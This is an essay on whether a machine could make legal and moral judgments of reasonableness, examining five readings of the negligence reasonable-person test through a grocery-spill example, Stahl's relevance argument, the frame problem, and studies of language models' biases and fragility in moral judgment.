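# Could a machine make moral judgments of reasonableness? The computational demands of moral reasoning and the Moral Turing Test

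## What a judgment of reasonableness is, and what a machine would have to do to make one

A judgment of reasonableness is a verdict on whether someone's conduct was good enough in the circumstances. People make such judgments about friends who arrive late and neighbours who are noisy. Courts make them most often in negligence cases, in which an injured person seeks compensation from whoever carelessly caused the injury. Whether a machine could make them depends partly on what computers can do, but the first question is what kind of judgment this is, and in particular whether it is a moral one.

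A shop leaves a spill on its floor for 25 minutes, and a customer slips on it. Everyone agrees on how long the spill was there, but someone must still judge whether the shop acted reasonably.

In an American court that someone is usually a jury, and the jurors apply the reasonable person test: they decide whether the shop acted as a reasonably prudent person would have acted in the circumstances. They first settle what happened and then evaluate it, but they get very little help with the evaluation. *The Reasonableness Machine* (Sheppard, 2021), a law review article on what it would take to automate the test, quotes a model instruction from Michigan. The judge tells the jurors that the law does not say what a reasonably careful person would have done and that this "is for you to decide."

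### Rules and standards

Lawyers call the reasonable person test a standard rather than a rule. A rule, such as a speed limit, states its conditions exactly, while a standard, such as reasonable care, takes judgment to apply. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) also use a grocery spill to illustrate this in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*. They point out that no law gives a store three minutes to clean up before liability begins, and that what is reasonable for one party may be unreasonable for another. If a legislature enacted a three-minute limit, jurors could decide the case of the 25-minute spill on the time alone. Without such a limit, they have to consider how busy the store was, who knew about the puddle and what else the staff had to do.

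The complaint that this is too loose is about as old as the test. In *Vaughan v. Menlove*, an 1837 English case about a hayrick that caught fire, the defence objected that the conduct of "a man of ordinary prudence" was too uncertain a rule to act upon (extract in Open Casebook's *The Modern Negligence Standard*). Courts kept the test anyway. Jaeger (2021) writes that reasonableness is central to the American tort system and that nobody agrees on its definition. But in *The Nature of Reasonableness*, Tobia, Hannikainen and colleagues (2025) argue, against the common assumption, that the concept has a core shared across languages, cultures and jurisdictions. If they are right, anyone building a machine to judge reasonableness would at least have a stable concept to model.

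Programmers prefer rules. According to Sheppard, tax software works well because the tax code consists mostly of rules, such as a ten per cent rate on a married couple's joint taxable income up to $19,050. He tested a standard on Siri, Apple's voice assistant. Siri set an alarm for 8:00, but when he requested one for "a reasonable wake-up time", it twice asked him to specify the time.

That was a fair picture of a common assistant in 2021, but it is out of date. A language model is a system that developers train on large amounts of text to continue it, and usually train further to answer questions. Patel and colleagues asked 26 language models 25 questions about reasonable quantities, such as how many minutes a typical police traffic stop should take and how many weeks a building project may overrun. They asked each model every question twenty times and collected numerical answers. Now that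 machines can give such answers, the harder problem is to say what question a machine would have to be answering for its answer to count as a judgment of reasonableness.

### Five readings of one test

The vagueness of the reasonable person test helps anyone who wants to automate it. Lawyers have proposed several interpretations (Sheppard distinguishes five), and some are close to rules. A legislature could favour the one that is easiest to program without seeming to repeal anything.

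On the average conduct reading, the shop was negligent if its 25 minutes was longer than the average for shops in comparable circumstances. On the Learned Hand reading, named after an American judge, the shop was negligent if a quicker clean-up would have cost less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the size of the loss. On the conventionalist reading, the shop was negligent if most shops in the relevant community clean up sooner, and people there expect this of one another and criticise those who fail to do it. On the moral reading, the jurors must evaluate the shop's conduct by moral principles and decide whether it took the care it owed its customers. On the deflationary reading, the test doesn't guide anybody, and its meaning is no more than a prediction of what jurors will decide.

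Four of these give a programmer something to measure or forecast: an average, a cost, a custom or a jury's behaviour. The fourth reading in the list, the moral conception of reasonableness, does not. The classic explanation comes from Francis Bohlen, who drafted the first *Restatement of Torts*, a summary of American law on civil wrongs. In *Mixed Questions of Law and Fact* (1924), which Sheppard quotes from a reprint, Bohlen wrote that what controls the judgment "is not what is, but what ought to be." He reasoned that if the reasonable man were simply the average man, the jury's question would be one of pure fact, though an enormous one, because it would cover the conduct of a great many other people. But the reasonable man is an ideal, a man not so absorbed in his own affairs that he disregards what his conduct does to others.

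Suppose a survey found that shops in the county leave spills for half an hour on average. On the average conduct reading, our shop acted reasonably, because it was five minutes faster than that. On Bohlen's view, the survey doesn't settle whether our shop was reasonable, because the county's shops may generally be careless. Even with perfect data on clean-up times, the jurors would still have to decide whether half an hour is good enough.

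UEFAP's *The Law of Negligence*, a teaching text, goes further. It argues that if the reasonable man only personifies the tribunal's own values, talking about what he would do is misleading because it sounds like a statement of fact, and it would be better to discuss directly how people ought to behave. This matters in practice for a machine, because there is no actual reasonable man whose habits it could look up.

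Bohlen's version of the moral reading does not require jurors to do moral philosophy, because his ideal man expresses public opinion about what is due to others, with the court or jury as its spokesman. It is also disputed whether American law contains a moral conception of reasonableness at all. In their fifty-state review of model jury instructions, Patrick Kelley and Laurel Wendt found no mention of fault, or of right and wrong. They concluded that the instructions direct jurors to an existing social standard. Sheppard relies on their review and accordingly ranks convention first for its fit with existing law, and the moral reading second.

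The evidence on how jurors and other laypeople actually judge reasonableness is mixed. Sheppard cites research by Neal Feigenson in which jurors thought about responsibility "in a personalized and moralized way", and he thinks jurors' own sense of right and wrong probably often affects the outcome. Tobia (2018) concluded from experiments on ordinary people that reasonableness is a hybrid notion, partly statistical and partly prescriptive, drawing on both what people do and what would be good. Tobia (2026), in *Reconstructing Reasonableness with Social Science*, holds that the accumulated results count against both a "demanding moral criterion" and intuitive cost-benefit analysis. A purely moral reading therefore seems too strong a description of how laypeople use the word. But because the hybrid notion is still partly prescriptive, a machine that handled only the statistical part would leave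 the judgment incomplete.

### What the moral reading demands of a machine

If the moral conception is correct, the jurors in the spill case need a standard, meaning a view of what a shop owes the people who walk through it. Legal theorists have proposed equality, corrective justice and virtue, among others, but have not agreed. On one family of views, which Sheppard takes from the tort theorist Benjamin Zipursky, jurors draw a line between the customer's right not to be injured and the shop's right not to be unduly restricted. These views do not add up anyone's well-being, so they give no formula for where to draw the line.

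The jurors also have to find the facts that matter, such as whether a customer had reported the puddle and whether the only clerk on duty was looking after someone who had fainted. The colour of the liquid matters only if it made the puddle hard to see against the tiles. The jurors weigh the shop's options against each other, including mopping at once, putting out a warning cone, closing the aisle and leaving the till unattended, and then answer yes or no.

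To make the same judgment, a machine would have to do each of these things or something equivalent. Sheppard calls the moral reading the most computationally demanding of the five and ranks it last both for the data it requires and for reliability. He argues that handwritten moral rules give satisfactory results only in narrow situations, whereas negligence covers almost anything people do. A system that learns from examples needs more data the more it responds to context. Even if the data existed, it would be hard to confirm that the system was reasoning as the test requires and not following some inscrutable statistical correlation.

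Sheppard published this about a year before the release of ChatGPT, and his estimate of how far off the technology lay is now out of date. The worry about correlations still applies even to a successful machine, because it concerns how anyone could tell what the machine was doing.

Some people hold that no amount of progress would be enough, because moral reasoning depends on features that belong to humans or other living creatures. Sheppard considers this view "not unreasonable". He finds support for the claim that human moral reasoning is bound up with consciousness and emotion, and for the claim that engineers will struggle to give machines either of these or a functional equivalent. Still, he does not think the arguments convincing enough to end the inquiry, mainly because not every version of the moral reading makes consciousness and emotion necessary conditions. (He adds that a few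 people believe computers are conscious already, citing a survey of university students in which 3% did. That carries little weight.)

Sheppard's main reply seems right as far as it goes. Humans judge the spill with feeling, but this doesn't show that a verdict reached without feeling would fail to be a moral judgment, or would be a worse one, as the sceptic needs to show. Sheppard does not claim to have shown the opposite, and he declines to predict whether machines will ever be conscious or feel anything.

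### Matching, reasoning and answering

"Could a machine judge the spill?" can mean at least three things, and an argument that settles one of them may have no bearing on the others.

The question can mean whether a machine's verdicts would match people's. Patel and colleagues tested this by surveying 500 people and comparing the distribution of their answers with that of the models' answers. They instructed the models to leave out any reasoning, and they state that they did not examine any specific reasoning process. Their finding that the models' answers generally track human ones is therefore evidence only about whether the verdicts match.

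The question can also mean whether the machine would reach its verdict by moral reasoning. Matching people's verdicts does not establish that. Sheppard mentions a study of the United States Supreme Court in which male advocates were more likely to win if listeners who heard less than three seconds of their speech perceived them as less masculine. A program could use that cue to improve its forecasts, but the cue would not count as a reason for the verdict. Conversely, a juror who disagrees with the other eleven may still be reasoning with great care about the shop's duties.

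Finally, the question can mean whether the machine could answer for its verdict. The shop that loses has to pay, and its owner may fairly want an explanation from someone who stands behind the decision and takes the blame if it was wrong. Sheppard connects this with deliberative democracy, the idea that citizens who take part in governing owe one another reasons that people seeking fair terms of cooperation would not reject. Jurors exchange such reasons when they deliberate. He considers the loss of this exchange a drawback of automation on all five readings, so it would apply even to a machine that merely computed averages.

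Some proposals for using language models in court leave humans responsible for justifying decisions. Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, suggests that judges use simulated lay judgments to check their own intuitions, so that a departure from lay understanding becomes visible as "a choice to be justified". The judge would have to justify that choice, while the model would only supply a baseline, without having to justify anything.

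A machine that answered for its own verdicts would come close to what philosophers call an artificial moral agent, a machine that can itself act morally or immorally. Authors differ on what this requires. The philosopher Catrin Misselhorn, whom Sheppard cites, names two dimensions of agency: an agent is in some sense the source of what it does, and it can act for reasons. Others ask for an understanding of right and wrong. Whether any present system comes close to qualifying depends largely on how much an author demands.

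The Moral Turing Test is a proposal for assessing a machine without settling what goes on inside it. Judges discuss morality with the machine and with a human, and the machine passes if they do no better than chance at telling which is which. In 2004 Bernd Carsten Stahl, who writes on the ethics of information technology, considered what would happen if the conversation kept to cognitivist ethics, the theories on which moral statements can be true or false. On such a theory, "the shop ought to have mopped sooner" is true or false, just as "the spill lay there for 25 minutes" is. Stahl expected the restriction to help the computer because it rules out appeals to emotion and intuition, which computers would presumably have trouble with. He still thought a computer was unlikely to pass any time soon.

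## Replacing the moral question with an average, a cost formula or a custom

A legislature that wanted machines to decide cases like the grocery spill could adopt a reading of the reasonable person test that leaves out the moral question, so the machines would not need to reason morally. For each such reading, Sheppard considers how much data a machine would need, the risk that it would reach bad results even with that data, and how well the reading fits the law that courts already apply.

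### An average of what others do

If "reasonable" means average conduct, a machine needs a reference group of people whose conduct counts as comparable and a record of what they did. It then computes the group's average and compares the defendant's conduct with it, which any computer could do. For all-or-nothing precautions, such as putting out a warning cone, it checks whether most of the group take them.

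For driving, much of the record may already exist. Sheppard cites an estimate that car accidents account for more than half of American tort trials and three-quarters of damage payouts, and he notes that cars now log their speed and braking while weather stations log the conditions. Other activities leave far fewer records. A company might know how often the operators of its Pirate Ship ride look up from the control panel, but a court could infer very little from that about the operator of a Tilt-A-Whirl. In a 2006 Michigan case, debris from a child's lawnmower had allegedly hit someone, and the court gave weight to the child's inspection of the grass beforehand. A GPS tracker in the mower would have recorded its path but not the inspection.

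Courts could fill the gaps with a default rule, such as one under which the injured person loses unless she can produce a reliable average. Sheppard objects that careless people would then escape liability whenever their carelessness was so unusual that no reliable average was available.

Even with full records, the programmer would have to choose a reference group. Suppose the county's shops take 30 minutes on average to clean up a spill, but its large supermarkets, which employ floor staff, take 12. The shop that took 25 minutes passes by the first average but fails by the second. The programmer can't tell from either average whether a small shop with one clerk should be compared with the supermarkets. Sheppard expects the trial to narrow the choice, because the parties argue over a specific act and a specific theory of what went wrong, but he concedes that the dispute might just move to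 the expert witnesses.

Putting the cut-off in the middle of the group is also odd. If the machine uses the median, which Sheppard notes can describe typical conduct better than the mean, it will judge about half the shops negligent, however careful they all are. If every shop halved its clean-up time, the median would halve too, and the same shops would still be liable.

Existing law gives this reading little support. No state's model jury instructions mention average conduct, and only South Carolina's describe the conduct of the average person. The two differ because the average person has hardly ever operated a crane, for example, and would probably do it worse than the average crane operator. Courts do not let even a number set by law settle whether conduct was reasonable. They generally refuse to hold that a driver was reasonable just because he kept under the speed limit, since the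 conditions may have called for a lower speed.

### A price for care

The cost formula comes from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). The defendant was careless if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. The court estimates all three as they stood before the accident. Given those numbers, the formula is a bright-line rule that decades-old computers could apply.

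Suppose that, in the spill case, an extra inspection of the aisles costs the shop $20 in staff time and cuts the chance that a customer falls during the shift from 0.2% to 0.1%. Suppose also that a fall causes a loss of $30,000. Because the inspection removes only half of the risk, the formula should use the reduction of 0.1 percentage points, which gives an expected saving of 0.001 × $30,000 = $30. This exceeds the $20 burden, so the shop was careless to skip the inspection.

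The answer depends on the $30,000, and somebody has to decide what goes into it. Suppose it consists of $6,000 for treatment, $13,000 for lost wages and $11,000 for pain. If the legislature tells the machine to leave out pain because it has no market price, the loss falls to $19,000 and the expected saving to $19, so the shop was not careless. The verdict is the same if pain stays in but the shop's typical customer is retired and has no wages to lose, because the loss is then $17,000. The verdict changes at a loss of $20,000, even though the puddle, the staff and the 25 minutes stay the same.

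Tsachi Keren-Paz, a legal scholar whom Sheppard cites, points out that under the formula the same risk may be negligent when it falls on rich people and acceptable when it falls on poor people. Damages awards already favour high earners, and the formula extends that difference to the prior question of whether anyone did wrong.

The probabilities are also hard to get. The shop should expect about twenty falls in 10,000 shifts without the extra inspection and about ten in 10,000 shifts with it. Counts that small vary by several falls through luck alone, so even this record would leave the size of the reduction uncertain. At two shifts a day, one shop would need more than thirteen years to collect each set of 10,000 shifts. The data would have to come from many shops, and someone would again have to decide which shops are comparable. Insurers hold a lot of this data, but they treat it as a trade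 secret.

Sheppard nevertheless ranks the formula above the average for reliability. He reasons that when accidents are rare, an error in a price does little damage, because the formula multiplies the price by a small probability. This is true of L, the loss, but not of B, the cost of the safeguard, which the formula does not multiply by anything. Sheppard's own illustration, a safeguard whose cost is uncertain by $10,000, concerns B. Even an error in L can matter. If the estimate of the loss is double the true figure, the expected saving is doubled too, which in the spill case could turn $15 into $30 and change the verdict.

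Trial courts rarely give juries the formula in negligence cases; Sheppard names Louisiana as the exception. Judge Richard Posner explained in *McCarty v. Pheasant Run* (1987) that the parties ordinarily don't give the jury the information it would need to fill in the variables. Hand himself had doubts, writing in *Conway v. O'Brien* (1940) that a solution always involves "some preference, or choice between incommensurables."

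A machine would overcome some of the usual objections to the formula, because it would do the arithmetic better than jurors and would not refuse to apply the formula out of distaste. But it would have no better way than Hand had of measuring a broken hip against an hour of staff time. Someone would have to decide in advance how much weight to give each, and the code would then include the preference that Hand mentioned.

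### A custom and the criticism behind it

On the conventionalist reading, the machine looks for a common practice that people hold one another to. Most shops may play music, but nobody blames a shop that doesn't, so playing music is only a habit. If most shops inspect their aisles every fifteen minutes, and people think badly of those that don't, the inspections are a convention, and a shop that left a puddle for 25 minutes has broken it.

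Sheppard starts from the philosopher David Lewis's definition of a convention, which required, among other things, that everyone in a population conform and expect everyone else to conform. That is too strict for negligence law, because if everyone conformed, no one could be sued for failing to. Sheppard instead requires the machine to find the relevant community and establish that a majority there take the precaution and that a majority expect and prefer others to take it.

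The second task is the same as in the average conduct reading. For the first, Sheppard turns to network science, which maps the links between people or organisations and identifies dense clusters. He reports that researchers had not agreed on what a community is and were still choosing the map's variables by hand. In the spill case, the community might be the shops on one street or the branches of a national chain, and the two groups may have different habits.

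For the third task, a machine has to find out what people think, which in practice means reading what they write. Sheppard suggests using sentiment analysis, software that infers an author's attitude from text. A machine could search reviews, complaints and trade manuals for criticism of shops that leave spills on the floor. In a 2017 test that he cites, researchers altered film reviews so that praise became criticism, for example by changing a comparison to a Dario Argento horror film into a comparison to a Jim Carrey comedy. The leading programs failed 80% of the time when the change depended on this kind of context.

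Language models have since become much better at such reading, so Sheppard now looks too pessimistic on this point in expecting a long wait. But better reading doesn't make the sample representative. Customers who expect nothing from a shop may not bother to complain, and a machine could easily count their silence as acceptance.

A custom may be unjust. Suppose every supermarket chain cleans up quickly in its prosperous branches and slowly in its poor ones, and customers on both sides of town have come to expect it. A slow shop in the poor district then complies with the local convention. Sheppard acknowledges that the conventionalist reading does not itself exclude racist or sexist conventions, even if other laws do. Hand recognized a related problem in *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 shipping case that Arbel quotes, where he wrote that reasonable prudence is in most cases common prudence, "but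 strictly it is never its measure." If an activity is too new to have a convention, the machine cannot give an answer, so the court again needs a default.

The case that this reading fits the law rests on Kelley and Wendt's review of jury instructions. In a passage from the review that Sheppard quotes, the jury determines whether the plaintiff "could reasonably have expected" the defendant to act differently. If "reasonably" adds anything to the meaning of that phrase, a machine could not apply the test just by tallying people's actual expectations. It would also have to work out which expectations people had a right to.

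### A forecast of the jury

Sheppard connects the deflationary reading with the view of Oliver Wendell Holmes, the American judge, that the law is a prophecy of what courts will do. On this reading, the machine fits a statistical model to the facts, jurors and verdicts of past cases, then outputs the verdict that a jury would probably have reached. This takes less data than the other approaches because the machine needs data only about jurors, not about everyone who has mopped a floor. Machine learning is also best at statistical prediction. But nobody knows whether jurors behave consistently enough for this to work.

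If a machine predicted jury verdicts well enough to replace juries, it would also have no new verdicts to learn from, while the world kept changing. Suppose that ten years later cleaning robots are common and a shop switches its robot off to save electricity. No jury has ever judged such a shop, so the machine can only extrapolate from verdicts about shops that used mops. The legal problem is worse, because a judge could hardly instruct jurors to decide a case by predicting how they will decide it.

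Sheppard sums up his comparison in a ranking, in which 1 is the best place.

| Reading | Data needed | Reliability | Fit with existing law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average conduct | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Learned Hand formula | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Convention | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Moral | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Deflationary | 1 | 1 (deeply uncertain) | 5 |

The numbers rank the readings but don't show how far apart they are. The two technical columns reflect the state of the art in 2021.

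### What people seem to mean by "reasonable"

A reading of "reasonable" might also be justified by matching what ordinary people have in mind, since they sit on juries. Kevin Tobia's 2018 experiments tested the average in this way. He asked people for the average, the ideal or the reasonable number for more than a dozen matters, such as the weeks someone waits for a criminal trial or the times a person calls their parents in a month. The reasonable numbers tended to fall between the average and the ideal. Sheppard reports that in one of the three experiments, people's averages did not significantly predict their reasonable numbers, but their ideals did, as did a combination of both. In the other two experiments, the averages did predict the reasonable numbers, but the combination explained more.

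Suppose people believe that shops take 30 minutes on average to clear a spill and would ideally take 4. If Tobia's pattern holds, they will call some time in between reasonable, perhaps 12 minutes. A machine that used the average would then excuse a shop that took 25 minutes, though most people would not. It would be too lenient in this way whenever people think that actual conduct falls short of the ideal.

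Jaeger set the conduct of others against cost. In four experiments he varied what participants learned about a defendant who had injured someone: how many people in the same position would have avoided the injury, and whether the precautions were worth their price under the Hand formula. When participants learned that 90% would have avoided it, they found the defendant negligent 77.3% of the time, against 50.5% when they learned that only 10% would have. Cost made almost no difference. They found negligence 66.5% of the time when the precautions were worth the price and 63.3% when they were not. Kip Viscusi's earlier survey of 500 Americans eligible for jury service, which Sheppard also cites, likewise found that people do badly at following the Hand formula. (Language models share the preference for conformity over cost, as Arbel found.)

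Jaeger concluded that lay people give much more weight to community custom, and much less to cost, than many theorists of negligence would expect. That tells against the cost formula as an account of lay judgment. But participants still found negligence 50.5% of the time when nine people in ten would have done no better than the defendant, so the results don't vindicate the average either. A machine that treated average conduct as reasonable would have cleared that defendant every time. As Sheppard points out, the experiments also can't show whether lay people rely on an average or a custom, because Jaeger did not separate what most people do from what people also demand of one another.

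The word "reasonable" seems to be more evaluative than descriptive. Baumgartner and Kneer examined a sample of its uses and found only 17.18% of them descriptive. They take this to challenge both purely descriptive accounts and hybrid ones such as Tobia's, at least as they define a hybrid. But they found several of the words judges use to explain "reasonable" to jurors, such as "ordinary" and "careful", to be descriptive. A programmer working from the jury instructions could therefore build an averaging machine in good faith. How people use a word is only indirect evidence of how they would decide a case, whereas Tobia's and Jaeger's participants at least had to give a number or a verdict.

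### Choosing a reading because a machine can run it

Sheppard expects that legislators who want automation soon and care less about fit with existing law will be drawn to the Hand formula and, to a lesser extent, the average. Convention could become more attractive than both as data gets cheaper. He describes these incentives without recommending that anyone give in to them.

A legislature could have good reasons to adopt the formula. Kenneth Simons, a torts scholar whom Sheppard cites, warns that juries which put a value on human life case by case will treat similar facts inconsistently. A published price would at least be the same for everyone, and voters could object to it. These arguments about fairness would be worth considering even if no computer existed. The fact that a program can run the formula is relevant to the cost of the trial, but not to whether the shop took the care it owed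 its customers.

A court that relied on the average or the custom could not find a whole trade careless, as it can under Bohlen's reading. A court using the cost formula still could in some cases, since every shop that skips a worthwhile inspection is careless under the formula, however many shops do so. But they would be careless only because the inspection was worth more than it cost. The formula has no variable for a customer's belief that the shop owed her a dry floor even at a cost of $40.

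These methods still require evaluative choices. Someone has to pick the reference group, put a price on the pain and decide who belongs to the community, before the customer has fallen and without hearing from her. Jurors who make such choices can at least argue about them with one another. The shop's owner would be told that she had acted unreasonably, which most people take as a criticism, even though the machine had shown only that she was slower than the median.

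The computations can still be useful. Courts already admit evidence of custom, and Sheppard thinks most states would also admit evidence of average conduct. A machine could supply both in far more detail than a witness can, leaving the verdict to the jury.

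## Finding which facts matter

Jurors in the spill case would ask whether anyone had reported the puddle, but not which day of the week it was. Any accident involves endless facts, such as the number of ceiling lights or the price of rice in the next aisle, and people ignore the irrelevant ones so easily that doing so hardly seems like a step in the judgment. Picking out the facts that bear on the moral evaluation is the relevance problem, which Stahl, in *Information, Ethics, and Computers* (2004), gives as the main reason computers would fail as moral judges.

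### Stahl's argument from meaning

Stahl starts from a textbook definition of information as data with meaning. The number 25 is data, and it becomes information when someone understands it as the number of minutes a shop left a puddle on its floor. He argues that moral evaluation needs information because nobody can judge an act without knowing something about the situation, the norms that apply and the likely outcome. Any real situation has a virtually infinite number of aspects, so the data that reaches a person or a computer is already a small selection of them. Stahl thinks only someone who understands what the situation means can make that selection well.

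Stahl takes his account of meaning from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held that a word's meaning lies in how people use it. On this view, people learn what "careless" means by using the word among others who blame them, correct them and accept their excuses. Stahl sees no way for computers to take part in using and developing a language. He concludes that they process data but never information, and so can't tell which data matter to the moral verdict.

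He confines the argument to cognitivist ethics because it suits the machine best. It does not require a judge to have any particular personal qualities, and it includes theories that seem made for computers. A utilitarian, who judges acts by the total well-being they produce, has to add up a great many gains and losses, which computers do faster than people. A Kantian asks whether everyone could act on the same principle. If everyone lied, nobody would believe anything and lying would stop working, so the principle of lying fails a test that is at least partly logical. Kantian ethics also demands impartiality, and a machine without emotions has no favourites. If computers fail even here, nobody can put the failure down to their lack of feeling. (Stahl thinks that the argument probably holds for non-cognitivist theories too, because they also require information.)

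Stahl gives the example of a person who pushes an old lady off the pavement and into the road. The push looks like a rescue if a mad skater was about to hit her, a favour if she had asked for it, and attempted murder if the person wanted a lorry to run her over. He adds other facts that may matter: whether she crossed safely or had an accident, whether the person had just taken drugs that impaired his judgment, and whether a bird flew past and startled him.

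The bird is the most instructive item on the list. Birds fly past many accidents without affecting who was to blame, and this one matters only because it startled him. Nobody drawing up a checklist of morally relevant things would have thought to include birds. Stahl claims more generally that no algorithm can decide in advance which data are relevant.

That is plausible, but it doesn't separate machines from people, who have no such algorithm either. People hear about the bird and then see that it matters, and a machine that did the same would not need a checklist. Stahl replies in effect that people manage because they are in the situation and help to create it by interacting with others. Taken literally, this would disqualify the jury, whose members were not there when the customer slipped and know the shop floor only from testimony. But they have spent years walking on wet floors and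 working in understaffed places. The defensible version of Stahl's premise therefore requires familiarity with the kind of life in which such things happen, rather than presence at the scene.

Stahl admits that his account is circular, since one must understand moral discourse to take part in it but can only come to understand it by taking part. Human beings get round this as they grow up. A child who understands little joins in a little, adults tell her off, and she understands more the next time. Stahl thinks a computer would have to learn in a similar way, because situations are too complex for programmers to supply the understanding in advance. It would need a body, emotions, a capacity to learn and an equal footing with the people it talked to. He saw a beginning in research on robots that learn by interacting with their surroundings.

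He limits his argument to the computers of 2004 and concedes that it would be difficult to show that computers will never understand meaning. He also notes that his position has ended up close to that of Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who argued for decades that human intelligence rests on bodily skills and shared background that nobody can write down as rules.

Once we accept that understanding comes by degrees, the circle is less of an obstacle. It remains open whether a machine could gain that understanding without a body and an upbringing. Language models learn in a way that Stahl did not consider, from an enormous written record of people blaming and excusing one another.

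### The frame problem and particularism

The relevance problem is related to one that artificial intelligence researchers met long before. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969), John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes wanted a program to reason in formal logic about the effects of actions. They found that they had to state what each action leaves unchanged as well as what it changes, a difficulty known as the frame problem. If a robot paints a box, the program can't conclude that the box is still in the same place unless the programmer has stated that painting doesn't move it. With 100 actions and 1,000 facts, a programmer might need close to 100,000 such statements. Logicians have since found compact ways to state that anything an action doesn't affect stays the same.

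Philosophers use "the frame problem" for the wider difficulty of working out which facts are relevant. Daniel Dennett illustrated it in *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) with a robot that has to fetch its spare battery from a room where a bomb is about to explode. The battery and the bomb are on the same wagon. The robot pulls the wagon out and blows up, because it did not work out that the bomb would come too. Its designers build a successor that checks the side effects of its plans, but the bomb goes off while it is still proving that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. The next robot sorts implications into relevant and irrelevant ones, and spends its time listing the thousands it has decided to ignore. Sorting them saves no work, because the robot has to examine each one before ignoring it.

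A programmer might still avoid this problem if the relevant kinds of fact always counted in the same direction. She could list warnings, requests, intentions to harm and so on, and have the machine look only for those. Particularists, of whom Jonathan Dancy is the best known, deny that this would work. They hold that general rules cannot capture moral judgment, because a fact that counts for an act in one case may count against it in another. A warning cone beside the puddle normally counts in the shop's favour. But if the shop leaves cones in every aisle all day, wet or dry, and its customers have learned to ignore them, the cone counts against the shop. In Stahl's example, the old lady's request excuses the push, unless she made it because she wanted to die under the lorry.

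Opponents of particularism reply that the cone only seems to count for the shop in some cases and against it in others. On their view, what counts in the shop's favour is a warning that customers are likely to heed, and this counts the same way everywhere. They may be right, but the programmer would still face the relevance problem. The machine would have to work out whether customers would heed the cone, and for that it needs facts about the shop's habits that no list of warnings contains.

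Another response is to let the machine learn from examples instead of writing rules for it. Misselhorn argues that even then, the extreme sensitivity to context that particularism demands is hard to implement. Suppose, for example, that 40 yes-or-no facts describe a case. If each fact always counts for the same amount, the machine has 40 weights to learn. But if any combination of facts can reverse the force of any other fact, the machine may need to treat every combination separately, and there are more than a trillion of them, which is more cases than any court has decided. In practice, a learning system generalises from old cases to similar new ones, but it has to learn which similarities matter, which is the relevance problem again.

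### Changing only the words

Anyone can test how well a machine finds the facts that matter by changing how a case is described. If it has found them, its verdict should stay the same when only the wording or an irrelevant detail changes, but should be open to change when a relevant fact does.

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared how language models and people respond to realistic dilemmas. According to a news report, Dolan's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (2025), their first experiment gave 13 dilemmas, such as whether to blow the whistle on unethical practices, to 285 Americans and four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The models tended to answer "no", so rephrasing a question so that "no" meant the opposite choice could reverse their recommendation. People's answers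 also changed somewhat with the wording, but they didn't favour "no". The models also had a stronger preference than people for doing nothing. Both biases appeared again in a later experiment with everyday quarrels from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?".

In their last experiment, Cheung and colleagues compared versions of a single model, Llama 3.1. The version trained further as a chatbot showed both biases strongly, and the version trained only to continue text did not. Neither version had a body or an upbringing, so lacking them can't explain the difference. This undermines the use of the biases as support for Stahl, although a machine that processes data without grasping their meaning might well show them.

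*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separated the components of the effect in ten newer models. A model that answers "no" to "Do you approve?" is rejecting the proposal, producing the word "no", and picking an option listed first or second. Huang varied these separately over 20 dilemmas and 1.35 million trials. On a scale where −1 means that the model says no both when asked whether it approves and when asked whether it opposes, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its reasoning mode off scored −0.91, although some of the data for that figure were missing. The word "no" accounted for 0.70 of this and the option's position for the rest. Turning the reasoning mode on moved the score 0.70 closer to zero. GPT-5.6-Luna, a newer model, was barely affected by the word, but without reasoning it tended to affirm whatever the question proposed, even when the options were labelled A and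 B.

Huang also let the models state in their own words what they would do, and had another model record each decision. These decisions agreed closely with the same models' numerical ratings (the median correlation was 0.87), so the models' verdicts were fairly settled and the yes-or-no format distorted them. That distortion is a concern for using a machine to apply the reasonable person test, which ends in a yes or a no. Huang's results are weaker evidence about the relevance problem, because Huang never changed the stories. Results of this kind also cast doubt on older research. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) re-examined dilemmas about self-driving cars whose brakes fail and found that previous conclusions about models' moral judgments "cannot be upheld".

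*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports how often models changed their verdicts on whole stories of everyday conflict when researchers rewrote the stories. Changing a story from first to third person flipped 27.3% of verdicts. Having the narrator ask "Am I at fault?" instead of the forum's cruder question flipped 21.3%. Adding a trivial detail, such as that a conversation took place over breakfast, flipped 6.9%.

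The two larger numbers probably overstate the models' sensitivity to mere wording. A person can be at fault without being an asshole, so verdicts on the two can reasonably differ. In one of the printed examples, on which at least three of the four models changed their verdict, an ex-boyfriend told the narrator to keep a gaming chair. In the original he says this after the break-up, but the third-person version leaves the break-up out. The break-up bears on whether the narrator may keep the chair, so a model that changed its verdict may have been responding to the missing fact rather than the change of pronoun. Changes like the breakfast detail are a cleaner test, and the verdicts held in more than nine out of ten of those cases.

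### Adding clutter and changing the facts

A consistent verdict could still rest on the wrong facts. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) therefore asked six models and a group of lay people which features of a story mattered morally, and why. Another 590 people then compared the answers in pairs. On twelve stories from published research, these assessors judged four of the six models better than the lay people at identifying the important features.

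Kilov and colleagues suspected that the stories themselves had made the important features easy to find. People who write such stories leave out irrelevant details, choose loaded verbs like "steal" and "lie", and end with an explicit dilemma. For a second experiment, the researchers prepared twelve new stories without the loaded language and with irrelevant details mixed in. This time no model did significantly better than the lay people at identifying the important features, and three did worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell furthest behind the lay people. Based on the published estimate, assessors would prefer its answers to theirs about 41% of the time. Yet all six models were as good as people at attaching reasons to the features they had found and at drawing a conclusion. In early 2025, at least, the models' weakness was in finding the facts that matter, as Stahl had predicted.

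The gap was modest, though, and the researchers compared the models with only the best lay answer to each story. Professional philosophers did no better than the lay people either. Perhaps philosophers are no better at spotting which facts matter, or perhaps they are and the assessors couldn't tell.

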